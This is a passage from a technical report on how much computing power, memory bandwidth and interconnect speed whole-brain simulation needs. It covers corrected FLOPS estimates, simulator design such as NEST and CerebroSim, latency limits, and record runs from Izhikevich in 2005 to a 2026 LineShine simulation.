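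That saving may not be real. For each model in his table, Izhikevich used a step length he considered accurate enough. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long worked out how short the steps had to be for an accurate solution, using three methods of solving the equations. Integrate-and-fire still needed the least computation, but Izhikevich's model and Hodgkin–Huxley needed about the same amount as each other. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range for Izhikevich's model that starts at about 10 operations per millisecond and runs into the thousands when accuracy matters. At 1,000 operations per millisecond, a brain made of these neurons would need nearly 10^17 FLOPS, not 10^15. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) noted that people had still widely accepted, for more than a decade, that Hodgkin–Huxley required a prohibitive amount of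 computation and that Izhikevich's model was much more efficient.

The number of compartments per neuron matters more than the choice of equations, because it can change the number of operations by a factor of up to 10,000. A neuron's branches can combine signals before the signals reach the cell body, and a model with one compartment can't represent this. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, two to five compartments are thought to be enough in many situations, but very detailed models could need hundreds or more. A review that Sandberg and Bostrom cite found that models with a few compartments can handle most of the computations known to matter to an animal, except possibly some complicated interactions within the branches. On that evidence, the 10,000-compartment model is cautious, and nobody has shown that a brain simulation needs that many.

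### Why the roadmap's figure is higher

The 10,000-compartment calculation gives 10^21 FLOPS, but the roadmap gives 10^22 for almost the same model. Sandberg and Bostrom rounded the computation for each compartment to 1,000 operations per millisecond. Their model takes ten steps per millisecond, and they counted the full 1,000 operations for each step. Correcting this double counting gives 10^21.

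An appendix to the roadmap contains the opposite mistake. It multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 compartments per neuron and 1,200 operations per compartment to get 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPS, but the 1,200 operations cover only a millisecond, so the total for a second is 1.2 × 10^21 operations.

After these corrections, all three calculations come to about a zettaflop. They aren't independent evidence for that figure, though, because they use the same number of compartments and the same number of operations per compartment.

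Unit errors are easy to find in this literature. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) correctly converts Izhikevich's figure to 1.2 million FLOPS per neuron, but then multiplies it by an estimate for the fruit fly's whole network that is already in FLOPS, and gets 1.2 × 10^15. Multiplying by the fly's number of neurons instead, about 140,000, gives 1.7 × 10^11 FLOPS, about 7,000 times less.

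### Where synapses enter

A brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron, so even a small cost per synapse can exceed the cost of the neurons. The roadmap includes a formula for this. In a time-driven simulation, which moves every neuron forward in equal steps, one second of brain time takes:

U × N/Δt + D × F × N × S operations

U is the number of operations needed to update a neuron once, N is the number of neurons, and Δt is the length of a step in seconds. D is the number of operations needed to deliver one spike through one synapse, F is the number of spikes each neuron fires per second, and S is the number of synapses per neuron. The first term covers the neurons, and the second covers the synapses.

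If delivering a spike to a synapse takes 10 operations, simulating 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, each with 10,000 synapses and firing once a second, needs 4.3 × 10^14 FLOPS for the neurons and 8.6 × 10^15 for the synapses. The synapses account for 95 percent of the total. With one-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, the synapses need the same number of operations, but their share falls to about 8 percent.

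The total for the simple neurons, 9 × 10^15 FLOPS, is about a thousandth of the 10^19 that the roadmap's factors for a spiking network imply. Both calculations allow 10 operations per synapse, but the roadmap's estimate includes them in every millisecond step, while the formula includes them only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once a second, a spike reaches each synapse in one step out of 1,000.

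In many models, the program doesn't need to update a synapse between spikes. For example, if a synapse's strength recovers along a known curve after each spike, the program can calculate the whole recovery when the next spike arrives. It can't do this so easily if the synapse has continuous chemistry, as in models where a flow of calcium controls learning. The program might have to update such a synapse at every step, which would bring the total back towards 10^19 operations a second.

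The result also depends on the firing rate, estimates of which range from 0.1 to 100 spikes a second. In the example, simulating the synapses would take between 8.6 × 10^14 and 8.6 × 10^17 FLOPS.

An event-driven simulation applies the same idea to neurons, updating each one only when it receives a spike. This saves less computation than it seems to, because a neuron with 10,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average. It also works poorly for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, because their voltages and channels change continuously. Zanichelli and colleagues still expect event-driven methods to reduce the computation needed for a whole brain by several orders of magnitude, because the program can update neurons at every time step and synapses only when spikes arrive.

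### Matching the brain's abilities

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) instead asked what speed would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do.

He compared the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge can show that a certain number of bricks is enough, but it can't rule out a cleverer design that uses fewer. He used the brain in the same way, as one example of a system with the right abilities, and tried four methods of estimation.

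**Modelling the cells.** He reasoned that a process inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model can leave out everything else. He assumed that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS. He allowed another 100 to a million FLOPS per neuron for calculating when it fires, which gives the same range. The upper end roughly covers a one-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model, which he thought many neuroscientists would consider more than necessary. He expected learning to fit within the range too, though he was much less sure of that.

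Some estimates start from one part of the nervous system and scale up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations a second, which scales up to 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells are far higher, perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOPS for the retina and 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Carlsmith also started from a program that classifies images, guessed what share of the visual cortex does similar work, and got 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS for the brain. He described some of the inputs as "very made-up".

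The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at the Landauer limit is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. A computer that erased only one bit per operation could therefore do 7 × 10^21 FLOPS on the brain's power, and one that erased as many bits per operation as today's multiplier circuits could do about 10^19. The brain may not compute by anything like floating-point operations, so a simulation could need more FLOPS than this method suggests, though Carlsmith thought that unlikely.

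**Communication.** AI Impacts (2015), a research group, compared spikes crossing synapses with a supercomputer following links in a large network. Supercomputers in its sample did about 600 FLOPS for each link they could follow per second. At that ratio, the brain would be equivalent to between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOPS. AI Impacts did not investigate whether the ratio is similar in brains, and Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly.

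Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent. He gave most weight to the first method. Its estimate could be too low if precise timing matters more than he assumed, or if neurons are much more complicated than he assumed. For example, he cites work in which researchers trained a deep neural network to imitate a neuron, which could imply about 10^21 FLOPS for a whole brain. The estimate could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, and because evolution couldn't redesign the brain from scratch. He found the reasons for a lower figure more convincing, but stressed that experts disagree.

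Later writers have mostly adopted his figure or one near it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10^15, but warns that the brain does not do floating-point arithmetic and that the exact timing of signals can matter. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a convenient unit, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, because the question "has no canonical answer". AI Impacts found published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28, and considered some not credible on their face.

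*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is more critical. It objects that Carlsmith doesn't estimate the computation needed to train a program with a brain's abilities, which could be far more than the computation needed to run it. This is true, but he had said so himself and left that problem to a colleague. The paper also says his methods converge on 10^15 to 10^21 FLOPS, which is not quite what he found. He thought that 10^15 was probably enough and that the true figure was unlikely to exceed 10^21. His preferred method gave 10^13 to 10^17.

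### Two questions with different answers

Carlsmith's estimate and the roadmap's can both be right, because a program can do what a brain does without simulating the brain. For example, Moravec estimated that doing the retina's job, which he took to be detecting edges and motion, takes 10^9 calculations a second. Predicting when the retina's output cells will fire takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing with current neural networks. Some of that gap exists because Moravec left out things the retina does, and some may exist because the networks are inefficient, but part of it is the extra computing needed to reproduce what the cells do.

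A faithful emulation of a human brain would have a human's abilities, so matching those abilities can't take more operations a second than the least demanding faithful emulation, but it could take far fewer. We therefore can't infer how much detail an emulation needs from a low estimate for matching the abilities. An emulation of a particular person would also have to keep most of that person's memories and skills, while Carlsmith's program could have entirely different ones.

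In 2005, Ray Kurzweil distinguished reproducing the brain's functions, which he estimated would take 10^16 calculations a second, from emulating the brain. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he put emulation at 10^19, because each of 10^16 synaptic events a second needs about 1,000 calculations. The paper states that, by his figures, computers had already reached the speed needed to simulate the brain. Supercomputers had reached his first figure, but in double precision they had not reached his second, and even LineShine reaches only about a fifth of it.

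If Carlsmith's best guess is right, computers have been fast enough to match human abilities for some time. A single Nvidia Blackwell chip can do 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in dense 16-bit arithmetic. Carlsmith warned, however, that the right software could be extremely difficult to create.

### What a zettaflop would buy

The next table shows how many human brains a zettaflop computer could simulate in real time at each level of detail, or the slowdown factor if it could not simulate even one. The figures are based only on arithmetic and apply only if the machine has enough memory, moves data fast enough and always runs at full speed.

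| Model | FLOPS for one brain in real time | With one zettaflop |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses updated only when spikes arrive | 9 × 10^15 | 110,000 brains |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with one compartment, without synapses | 1.0 × 10^17 | 9,700 brains |
| Spiking network (roadmap) | 10^18 | 1,000 brains |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with 10,000 compartments | 1.0 × 10^21 | About one brain |
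| Electrophysiology (roadmap) | 10^22 | Slowdown of 10 |
| Metabolites (roadmap) | 10^25 | Slowdown of 10,000 |
| Locations of proteins (roadmap) | 10^30 | Slowdown of a billion |

Multiplying the roadmap's factors for a spiking network correctly gives a hundred brains rather than a thousand. A simulation that runs 10 times slower than a brain takes ten days to simulate one day, which is still usable for research. At a slowdown of 10,000, one second of brain time takes almost three hours and a day takes 27 years. At a slowdown of a billion, one second takes 32 years.

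Whether a zettaflop computer could run a brain therefore depends on which model is good enough. If a spiking network is enough, a zettaflop is far more speed than the simulation needs. By the roadmap's printed figure, LineShine already does arithmetic fast enough to run two such brains in real time, and by the corrected figure it would take about 4.5 seconds to simulate one second of one brain. If the simulation has to include chemistry at the roadmap's level of detail, a zettaflop is far too slow for real time. Reaching a zettaflop would make real-time simulation newly possible only if the necessary level of detail is between these two, in the range of detailed electrical models.

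Even there, a slower computer could do the experiment. The 10,000-compartment model would have a slowdown of about 470 on LineShine and, in 32-bit arithmetic, about 29 on Colossus 2. These figures assume the machines run at full speed, which real programs rarely reach. If a simulation reached only about 1 percent of full speed, as the HPCG test does on LineShine, every slowdown in this section would be about 100 times larger.

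A simulated brain also needs a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a body muscle by muscle would take around 10^14 FLOPS, and a convincing environment for all the senses several times that. Together, these would need as much computation as the integrate-and-fire neurons alone, but less than a thousandth of the roadmap's figure for a spiking network.

### Experiments that could settle the level of detail

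Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for brain emulation "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They worked out two reference cases for the human brain. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The other has five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses that temporarily weaken or strengthen with use. They estimate that a large AI cluster could do the arithmetic.

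Neither case is an upper limit, because both leave out glia (the brain cells that aren't neurons) and the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. They also leave out the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so the simulated brain could not learn anything new.

Faster computers alone won't narrow the range. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, which are small enough to study completely. Researchers would record an animal's neural activity, then map the wiring and the molecules at the synapses of the same animal. They would also switch individual neurons on and off with light, because passive recordings often fit several models equally well.

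Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested starting with the most detailed model that researchers could build from such data, then simplifying it one feature at a time. Researchers might, for example, replace the chemistry at each synapse with a simple rule or merge the compartments of each neuron. If the network still behaved in the same way, the detail they had removed was unnecessary, at least for the behaviour they had tested. If it didn't, they would have found a level of detail that an emulation can't go below.

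These experiments need little computing. The worm has about 300 neurons. Even with 10,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron, far more than such small cells need, simulating it would take 3.6 × 10^12 FLOPS, which a single graphics chip can supply. At the roadmap's estimate for simulating metabolites, about 10^14 FLOPS per neuron, the worm would need 30 petaflops, a small fraction of LineShine's speed. A fruit fly would need 1.7 petaflops for the compartments and 14 exaflops for the metabolites, which LineShine could simulate about six times slower than real time.

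Results from small animals may not carry over to people. Many of the worm's neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and human neurons have much larger branching trees. Worm studies could show whether a simulation can leave out most of the chemistry, but finding out whether a human neuron needs five compartments or 10,000 would take similar comparisons on mammalian neurons. The number of compartments alone could change the required speed by a factor of 2,000.

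## Memory and communication in a brain simulation

A computer that simulates a brain spends much of its time fetching synapses from memory and waiting for spikes from other processors, so its FLOPS are a poor guide to how fast the simulation will run. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on LineShine with 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The run sustained 24.4 petaflops, about 1 percent of the nodes' combined peak of 2.2 exaflops. LineShine reaches a similar percentage on the HPCG benchmark. A zettaflop machine built in the same proportions would sustain about 11 exaflops on this program.

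### One cycle of a simulation

A large simulation runs as many processes, copies of the program that each have their own memory and their own share of the neurons. Each process also stores the synapses that lead into its neurons. NEST, a widely used simulator for networks of point neurons, repeats four phases:

1. In the update phase, each process moves its neurons forward in time and records which of them fired.
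2. In the collocate phase, it gathers the new spikes into a buffer for sending.
3. In the communicate phase, all the processes exchange spikes. None can continue until the slowest has finished.
4. In the deliver phase, each process looks up the synapses that an incoming spike reaches and adds each one's weight to the input of its target neuron. Every neuron has a row of slots for future time steps, so with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a spike that takes 1.5 milliseconds to arrive goes into the slot 15 steps ahead.

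Delivering a spike can take as little arithmetic as one addition per synapse, but the target neurons are scattered through memory. Data takes about 90 nanoseconds to arrive from memory, and in that time one LineShine core could do almost 18,000 floating-point operations.

Programmers avoid part of this wait by requesting data early. CerebroSim requests the next synapse's data while it is still processing the current one. Requesting data further ahead made the simulation slower, because few synapses are active at any moment and the program fetched data for many it didn't need.

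Cores that share memory can also interfere with each other. If two of them add a weight to the same neuron at once, one of the additions can disappear. Programs usually prevent this with locks, which make one core wait for the other. CerebroSim instead gives each target neuron to a single thread (a stream of instructions running on one core). Every thread scans all the incoming spikes but processes only the synapses that lead to its own neurons.

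### Where the time goes

Speeding up one phase of the cycle tends to make another the bottleneck. *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, 2026) recounts that early programs sent every spike to every process, so communication took most of the time. Once programs sent spikes only where they were needed, delivery became the slowest phase.

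*Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) reports that spike delivery took 3.9 times as long with 512 processes as with 2. Beyond 512, communication time grew until delivery accounted for less than half of the total time. Later versions of NEST deliver spikes faster. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) reports that delivery time on one test network fell by 45 percent and total time by 26 percent, which left communication as the larger obstacle for big simulations.

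Lober and colleagues measured a model based on macaque visual cortex, with 16.6 million neurons and 6,000 synapses per neuron. On 128 processes, the simulation took 22.7 times as long as the brain time it covered. For each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, an average process needed 1.6 milliseconds to deliver spikes, update neurons and collect the new spikes. That is 16 times as long as the brain time, or about 70 percent of the total run time, so exchanging spikes and waiting must have taken most of the rest.

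Standard tests of the network showed that it could have moved the data much faster than the communicate phase did. Most of that phase was waiting for the slowest process. If a cycle takes a process a time μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ, then S cycles take:

S × (μ + ξσ)

Here ξ is the number of standard deviations by which the slowest process's time exceeds the average. Real process times don't follow a bell curve. If they did, ξ would be about 2.6 for 128 processes and 4.6 for the 295,000 that CerebroSim used, so a much larger machine would not wait much longer. But the longest cycle that Lober and colleagues recorded took 18 milliseconds, 11 times the average. One such delay holds up every process, and this will happen more often as the number of processes grows.

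The most time-consuming step in a simulation depends on how detailed the neurons are. Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019), in *Telling neuronal apples from oranges*, used a mathematical model of the hardware to predict the running time of three published brain models. For simple point neurons on a single node, delivering spikes took more than 60 percent of the time. For neurons with detailed branches, calculating the currents through synapses and ion channels took almost 60 percent, and updating the states of those synapses and channels took most of the rest.

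They also found that adding hardware narrows the speed gap between simple and detailed models. On 10 processes, a large network of simple point neurons would run about 10,000 times as fast as one of detailed neurons. On a large cluster, it would run only about 100 times as fast, because the cluster's communication network would limit the speed of both simulations.

### Bandwidth or delay

Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. They point out that processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold over the same interval. El Capitan is 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but has only 540 times its memory.

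The evidence is strong on memory but mixed on bandwidth between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found this bandwidth to be a bottleneck. They also cite Cremonesi and Schürmann, who found that network bandwidth was never the main limit in the cases they examined. For large clusters, the main limit was latency, the delay before even a short message arrives. Lober and colleagues found that neither bandwidth nor latency explained most of the communication time in their runs.

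Bandwidth could still become a problem at the scale of a human brain. In CerebroSim, the average message is 357 bytes and the average process sends to about 19,000 others. If every process sent its message separately to each of them in every step, the network would carry 2 terabytes per step. Even at full speed, the network links of the 18,432 nodes would take about half a millisecond to transfer this much data, five times the usual step of 0.1 milliseconds.

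Network links also can't reach full speed with such short messages. Feng and colleagues say that links usually need packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes to approach their peak bandwidth. Their program therefore combines messages going in the same direction and sends them through intermediate processes, which unpack and regroup them. It also uses the brain's signal delays, so a spike that isn't due for another 50 steps can travel while the processors are calculating. Together, these measures made the program 59 to 262 percent faster than one that used standard communication routines.

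Communicating while calculating saves the full communication time only if the calculation takes at least as long. When Feng and colleagues doubled the number of nodes running a model of half a brain, from 9,216 to 18,432, it ran only about 1.5 times as fast.

### Memory for synapses and compartments

A synapse with a fixed weight needs about 8 to 10 bytes: four to identify the target neuron, two to four for the weight and two for the delay. 10^14 synapses take up 0.8 petabytes at 8 bytes each, and 10^15 take up 10 petabytes at 10 bytes each.

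LineShine has about 1.5 petabytes of fast memory in the same package as its processors and 11.6 petabytes of slower memory. It could keep the smaller set of synapses entirely in fast memory, while the larger set would take up most of its combined memory. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and the 3.3 petabytes in DeBenedictis's zettaflop design would each hold the smaller set but not the larger. Simulating synapses that learn takes more memory. A four-byte running total for each synapse would add 0.4 to 4 petabytes.

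Real programs store indexes, buffers and neurons as well as synapses. CerebroSim needs at least 4,608 nodes to run its whole-brain model. Those nodes have 2.65 petabytes of memory, so the program uses at most 27 bytes per synapse, including all the other data it stores.

Memory capacity is therefore not a serious obstacle for point neurons, but bandwidth is a tighter limit. If every neuron fires once a second, each synapse receives one spike a second. Processors fetch memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes, so delivering a spike to one synapse may require one block for the synapse and another for the target neuron's input. At 128 bytes per delivery, a real-time simulation would move 13 to 130 petabytes a second. LineShine's fast memory can supply about 180 petabytes a second, which would be just enough if it held all the data. If the neurons fired ten times a second, it would not be enough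 for 10^15 synapses.

Dividing every neuron into 10,000 compartments would give a simulated brain about 10^15 compartments. Each would need about 100 bytes, enough for twelve FP64 numbers: the voltage, three values for the state of the ion channels, and eight constants that describe the membrane and the connections to neighbouring compartments. The total would be about 100 petabytes, nearly eight times LineShine's memory.

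The simulation would also have to read all of this data every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10^21 bytes a second. With 120 operations per compartment in each step, it would move 0.83 bytes per operation. LineShine's fast memory supplies only 0.066 bytes per operation at peak speed, so the simulation could run at no more than about 8 percent of that speed.

A zettaflop machine with LineShine's ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed would therefore simulate this brain about 15 times slower than real time, even though its arithmetic speed is close to what real time requires. To run in real time, it would need about 15 times the memory bandwidth.

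As a check on these sums, the first column of figures in the table gives Cremonesi and Schürmann's predictions. The other columns scale these up to 86 billion neurons and compare the result with LineShine's fast memory.

| Model | Memory traffic per neuron, per millisecond of brain time | Whole brain in real time (exabytes per second) | Multiple of LineShine's bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, simple synapses | 8 kilobytes | 0.7 | 4 |
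| Point neurons, synapses with changing conductance | 130 kilobytes | 11 | 60 |
| Detailed neurons | 59 megabytes | 5,100 | 28,000 |

The prediction for detailed neurons is five times the 10^21 bytes a second calculated above, partly because it includes synapses. The middle row shows that memory traffic can rise sixteenfold without adding branches to the neurons. In the simplest models, a spike adds a fixed current to the target neuron. In more realistic models, a spike opens channels, and the resulting current depends on the neuron's voltage, so the program has to recalculate the current at every step.

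Programmers can reduce this traffic by changing the order of the work. A processor can take one neuron through all the steps until the next exchange of spikes and then start on the next neuron, instead of moving every neuron forward one step at a time. The neuron's data can then stay in the cache, a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. A neuron with 10,000 compartments would need about a megabyte of cache, which is feasible. If the processes exchanged spikes only once a millisecond, the program would reread its data from main memory a tenth as often, and the slowdown could fall from 15-fold to about 1.5-fold. The method would save nothing if they had to exchange spikes at every step.

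### Why one brain can't run much faster

The shortest synaptic delay in the model determines how often processes have to exchange spikes. If a spike takes at least 0.1 milliseconds to affect another neuron, each process can calculate 0.1 milliseconds of activity before it needs the spikes from other processes.

*Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* describes a test network that ran 1.3 times slower than real time when the shortest delay was 1 millisecond, and 7.3 times slower when it was 0.125 milliseconds.

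A simulation that runs faster than real time has to exchange spikes proportionally more often. The table shows how far light travels between exchanges. Two processors that must send each other spikes at every exchange can be no farther apart than this.

| Speed of the simulation | Shortest delay of 0.1 ms | Shortest delay of 1 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | 30 km | 300 km |
| 1,000 times real time | 30 m | 300 m |
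| A million times real time | 3 cm | 30 cm |

These distances leave no time for calculation or for the network equipment. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop through the network. Even if the calculations took no time and every message needed only one hop, a model with a 0.1-millisecond delay could run at most about 93 times faster than real time. In a cluster as large as those Oracle sells, where a signal takes 20 microseconds to cross the site, the limit would be 5 times real time.

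A zettaflop computer may therefore be unable to run a brain a thousand times faster than real time, even if it has a thousand times the arithmetic speed needed to run one in real time. It might instead run a thousand brains side by side at normal speed, because separate brains don't have to exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds.

Simulations can run very fast if the network is small enough to fit on a chip. Cremonesi and Schürmann mention Spikey, a chip that imitates neurons with analogue circuits and can run about a thousand times faster than real time. Simulating a whole brain at that speed would require fitting all the processors, memory and cooling into a space no more than tens of metres across, and connecting them with a network much faster than LineShine's. Physics doesn't rule this out, but adding more of today's nodes would make the machine larger and the delays longer.

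### Keeping linked neurons together

Most connections in the cortex are either short and fast or long and slow. According to Lober and colleagues, signals between visual areas in the macaque travel at about 3.5 metres a second, so they take several milliseconds to cross a connection a few centimetres long. NEST normally assigns neurons to processes in turn, without regard to these delays, to give each process an equal amount of work. This puts neighbouring neurons on different processes, so the shortest delay in the network determines how often all the processes must exchange spikes.

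Lober and colleagues instead gave each process one whole area of the cortex, so spikes within an area, whose delays could be as short as 0.1 milliseconds, stayed on one process. Delays between areas were at least 1 millisecond, so all the processes had to exchange spikes only every tenth cycle. The slowdown fell from 22.7 to 15.7.

Grouping D cycles together should reduce waiting by a factor of √D, because fast and slow cycles partly cancel out. For ten cycles, that would be a 68 percent reduction, but the measured reduction was 48 percent. The cycles cancel out less than expected because a process that is running slowly tends to stay slow for thousands of cycles.

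The new arrangement also made delivery 25 percent faster. When a spike reaches a thread, finding its first synapse usually means going to a new place in main memory, but any further synapses are stored next to it. If neurons have K synapses each, spread at random over T threads, the share of synapses that require a new search is approximately:

(T/K) × (1 − e^(−K/T))

If a neuron's 6,000 synapses are spread randomly over 6,144 threads, the number of threads its spikes must reach is 64 percent of the number of synapses. Keeping each area on one process reduces this to 40 percent. On a machine with millions of cores, like LineShine, random placement would bring it close to 100 percent, because few of a neuron's targets would share a thread.

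The method will be harder to use for a human brain. Feng and colleagues put 16 billion neurons in the cortex. If the cortex has about a hundred areas, each has around 160 million neurons, and the synapses in one area would fill the memory of 3 to 32 LineShine nodes. The nodes that share an area would still have to exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds, but they could be close together, and only the slower connections would have to cross the whole machine.

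### Regenerating connections

A program can save memory by recalculating synapses instead of storing them. Many brain models assign connections at random according to a rule, such as the probability that a neuron in one region connects to a neuron in another. A computer's random numbers come from a formula, so the same starting number, or seed, always produces the same sequence. When a neuron fires, CerebroSim can compute that neuron's seed and regenerate its targets, weights and delays.

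Feng and colleagues tested this on 144 nodes, with a model of about 0.78 percent of the brain's regions. A more compact index reduced memory use to 65 percent of the original, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 21.8 percent. They report a negligible effect on running time. If the same saving applied to all 10 petabytes in the larger estimate, about 2.2 petabytes would remain.

However, the method works only if the synapses never change. If they learn, the program would have to store at least the changes. The method also can't reproduce the wiring of a particular brain, because a short formula can't be expected to generate the connections that a person's genes and experience have produced. Regeneration is useful for simulating a typical brain, but an emulation of a particular brain would have to store that brain's connectome.

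### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers are designed around neurons and spikes. They usually keep memory close to the circuits that use it and do work only when a spike arrives. SpiNNaker connects many simple, low-power processors through a network built to carry small messages quickly, which directly addresses the latency problem. Its successor, SpiNNaker 2, takes the same general approach.

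Specialised hardware such as SpiNNaker doesn't remove the limit on memory bandwidth. Cremonesi and Schürmann cite an analysis that found SpiNNaker could run only some types of synapse in real time, because its nodes couldn't read the data for more complicated ones quickly enough. They also cite a SpiNNaker simulation of a small piece of cortex with 80,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses. Lober and colleagues report that conventional supercomputers can match SpiNNaker's speed and energy use on this kind of circuit, so specialised hardware hasn't yet shown a clear advantage there.

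Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories, is much larger, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Seventy-five of these machines would have as many neurons as a human brain. But Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with 1,200 to 12,000 in the brain, so holding all the brain's synapses would take 780 to 7,800 machines.

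## What the largest brain simulations have done

Since 2005, computers far slower than a zettaflop machine have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. The fastest of these runs with a published slowdown took 65 seconds to simulate one second, on hardware about a ten-thousandth as fast as a zettaflop machine. All the human-scale runs used point neurons and statistical wiring, and none produced behaviour of its own. The largest detailed simulation, of a mouse's cortex, has only about 9 million neurons.

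### The record runs

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 10^15 | Point | Cluster of 27 processors | 4.3 million | Statistical rules, regenerated during the run |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | About 9 trillion | Point | Blue Gene/P, 147,456 processors | 643 per spike per second | Statistics from cat visual cortex |
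| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | About 10^14 | Point, simplified for chip design | Sequoia | 1,542 | Statistics based on macaque brains |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | K computer, about 83,000 processors | About 2,400 | Random |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 | Statistics from one person's brain scans |
| Allen Institute and Japanese partners, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartment | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | About 32 | Mouse cell and connection atlases |
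| Jülich and partners, 2025 (projection only) | 20 billion | 10^14 | Point | JUPITER | – | Random |
| Sun Yat-sen University, 2026 | 86 billion | 10^14 | Point | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not stated | Statistics from brain scans |

Izhikevich announced the 2005 run on his website. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days. His cluster could not store the model's almost 10^15 synapses, so the program kept regenerating them, as CerebroSim can do now. He wanted to find out what a simulation of that size would require, and didn't claim to have learned much about the brain.

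The Japanese institute RIKEN said the purpose of the 2013 K computer run was to test the limits of the software and the machine, according to *An 83,000-Processor Supercomputer Can Only Match 1% of Your Brain*, a Gizmodo article reprinted by TOP500. The team connected 1.73 billion neurons at random and needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which surveys earlier simulations, gives slightly larger figures for a run on 82,944 nodes: 1.86 billion neurons, 11.1 trillion synapses and 2,482 seconds.

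The 1 percent in the headline matches the network's share of a brain's synapses, if a brain has 10^15. The network had 2 percent of a brain's neurons, by the usual count of 86 billion. It used about a petabyte of memory, or 96 bytes per synapse, although the data for each synapse took up only 24 bytes. CerebroSim now needs at most 27 bytes per synapse for everything it stores, partly because its synapses don't change through learning.

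### The dispute over IBM's "cat brain"

In November 2009 IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. The team's paper, *The cat is out of the bag*, gives the size in its subtitle as 10^9 neurons and 10^13 synapses. *Digital Twin Brain* lists the simulation at 1.617 billion neurons but only 0.887 trillion synapses, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. A figure of 8.87 trillion would match the subtitle, and the machine's 144 terabytes of memory would then allow a plausible 16 bytes per synapse.

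IBM's simulation ran 643 times slower than real time with neurons firing once a second on average, and the slowdown rises in proportion to the firing rate. A simulated second took about 11 minutes, and would have taken 75 minutes at seven spikes a second.

Markram, who was building much more detailed models of rat cortex, called the claim a hoax in a letter to IBM's chief technology officer. His main objection was that IBM's neurons were points, without the branches and ion channels of real cells. In his view, anyone with a big enough computer could make a billion points interact, and this did not simulate a cat's brain.

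Markram was right that matching a cat's number of neurons doesn't reproduce its brain. IBM's network had statistical wiring and did nothing that a cat does. But Markram was also a competitor, and he assumed that a brain simulation needs to include neurons' branches and ion channels, which was an open question in 2009 and still is. The paper's subtitle, which gives only the network's size, was easier to defend than the comparison with a cat.

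IBM's 2012 simulation had 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as a human brain. It had only about 200 synapses per neuron because the team was modelling a planned computer chip, not a real brain. Popular Science's *Supercomputer Takes 40 Minutes To Create Super-Detailed Model Of 1 Second* reports that the run took several hours. IBM said the simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so a few hours would cover less than ten seconds of activity.

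### A human-scale network fitted to one person's brain scans

The Fudan University network came closer to modelling a particular brain. Lu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, built it from MRI scans of one of the authors:

1. They divided the brain into 23,863 voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, and shared out 86 billion neurons among them in proportion to the grey matter in each. An average voxel received 3.6 million neurons.
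2. They used a scan that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres to estimate how likely neurons in one voxel were to connect to neurons in another. Only 0.72 percent of the possible pairs of voxels had any connection.
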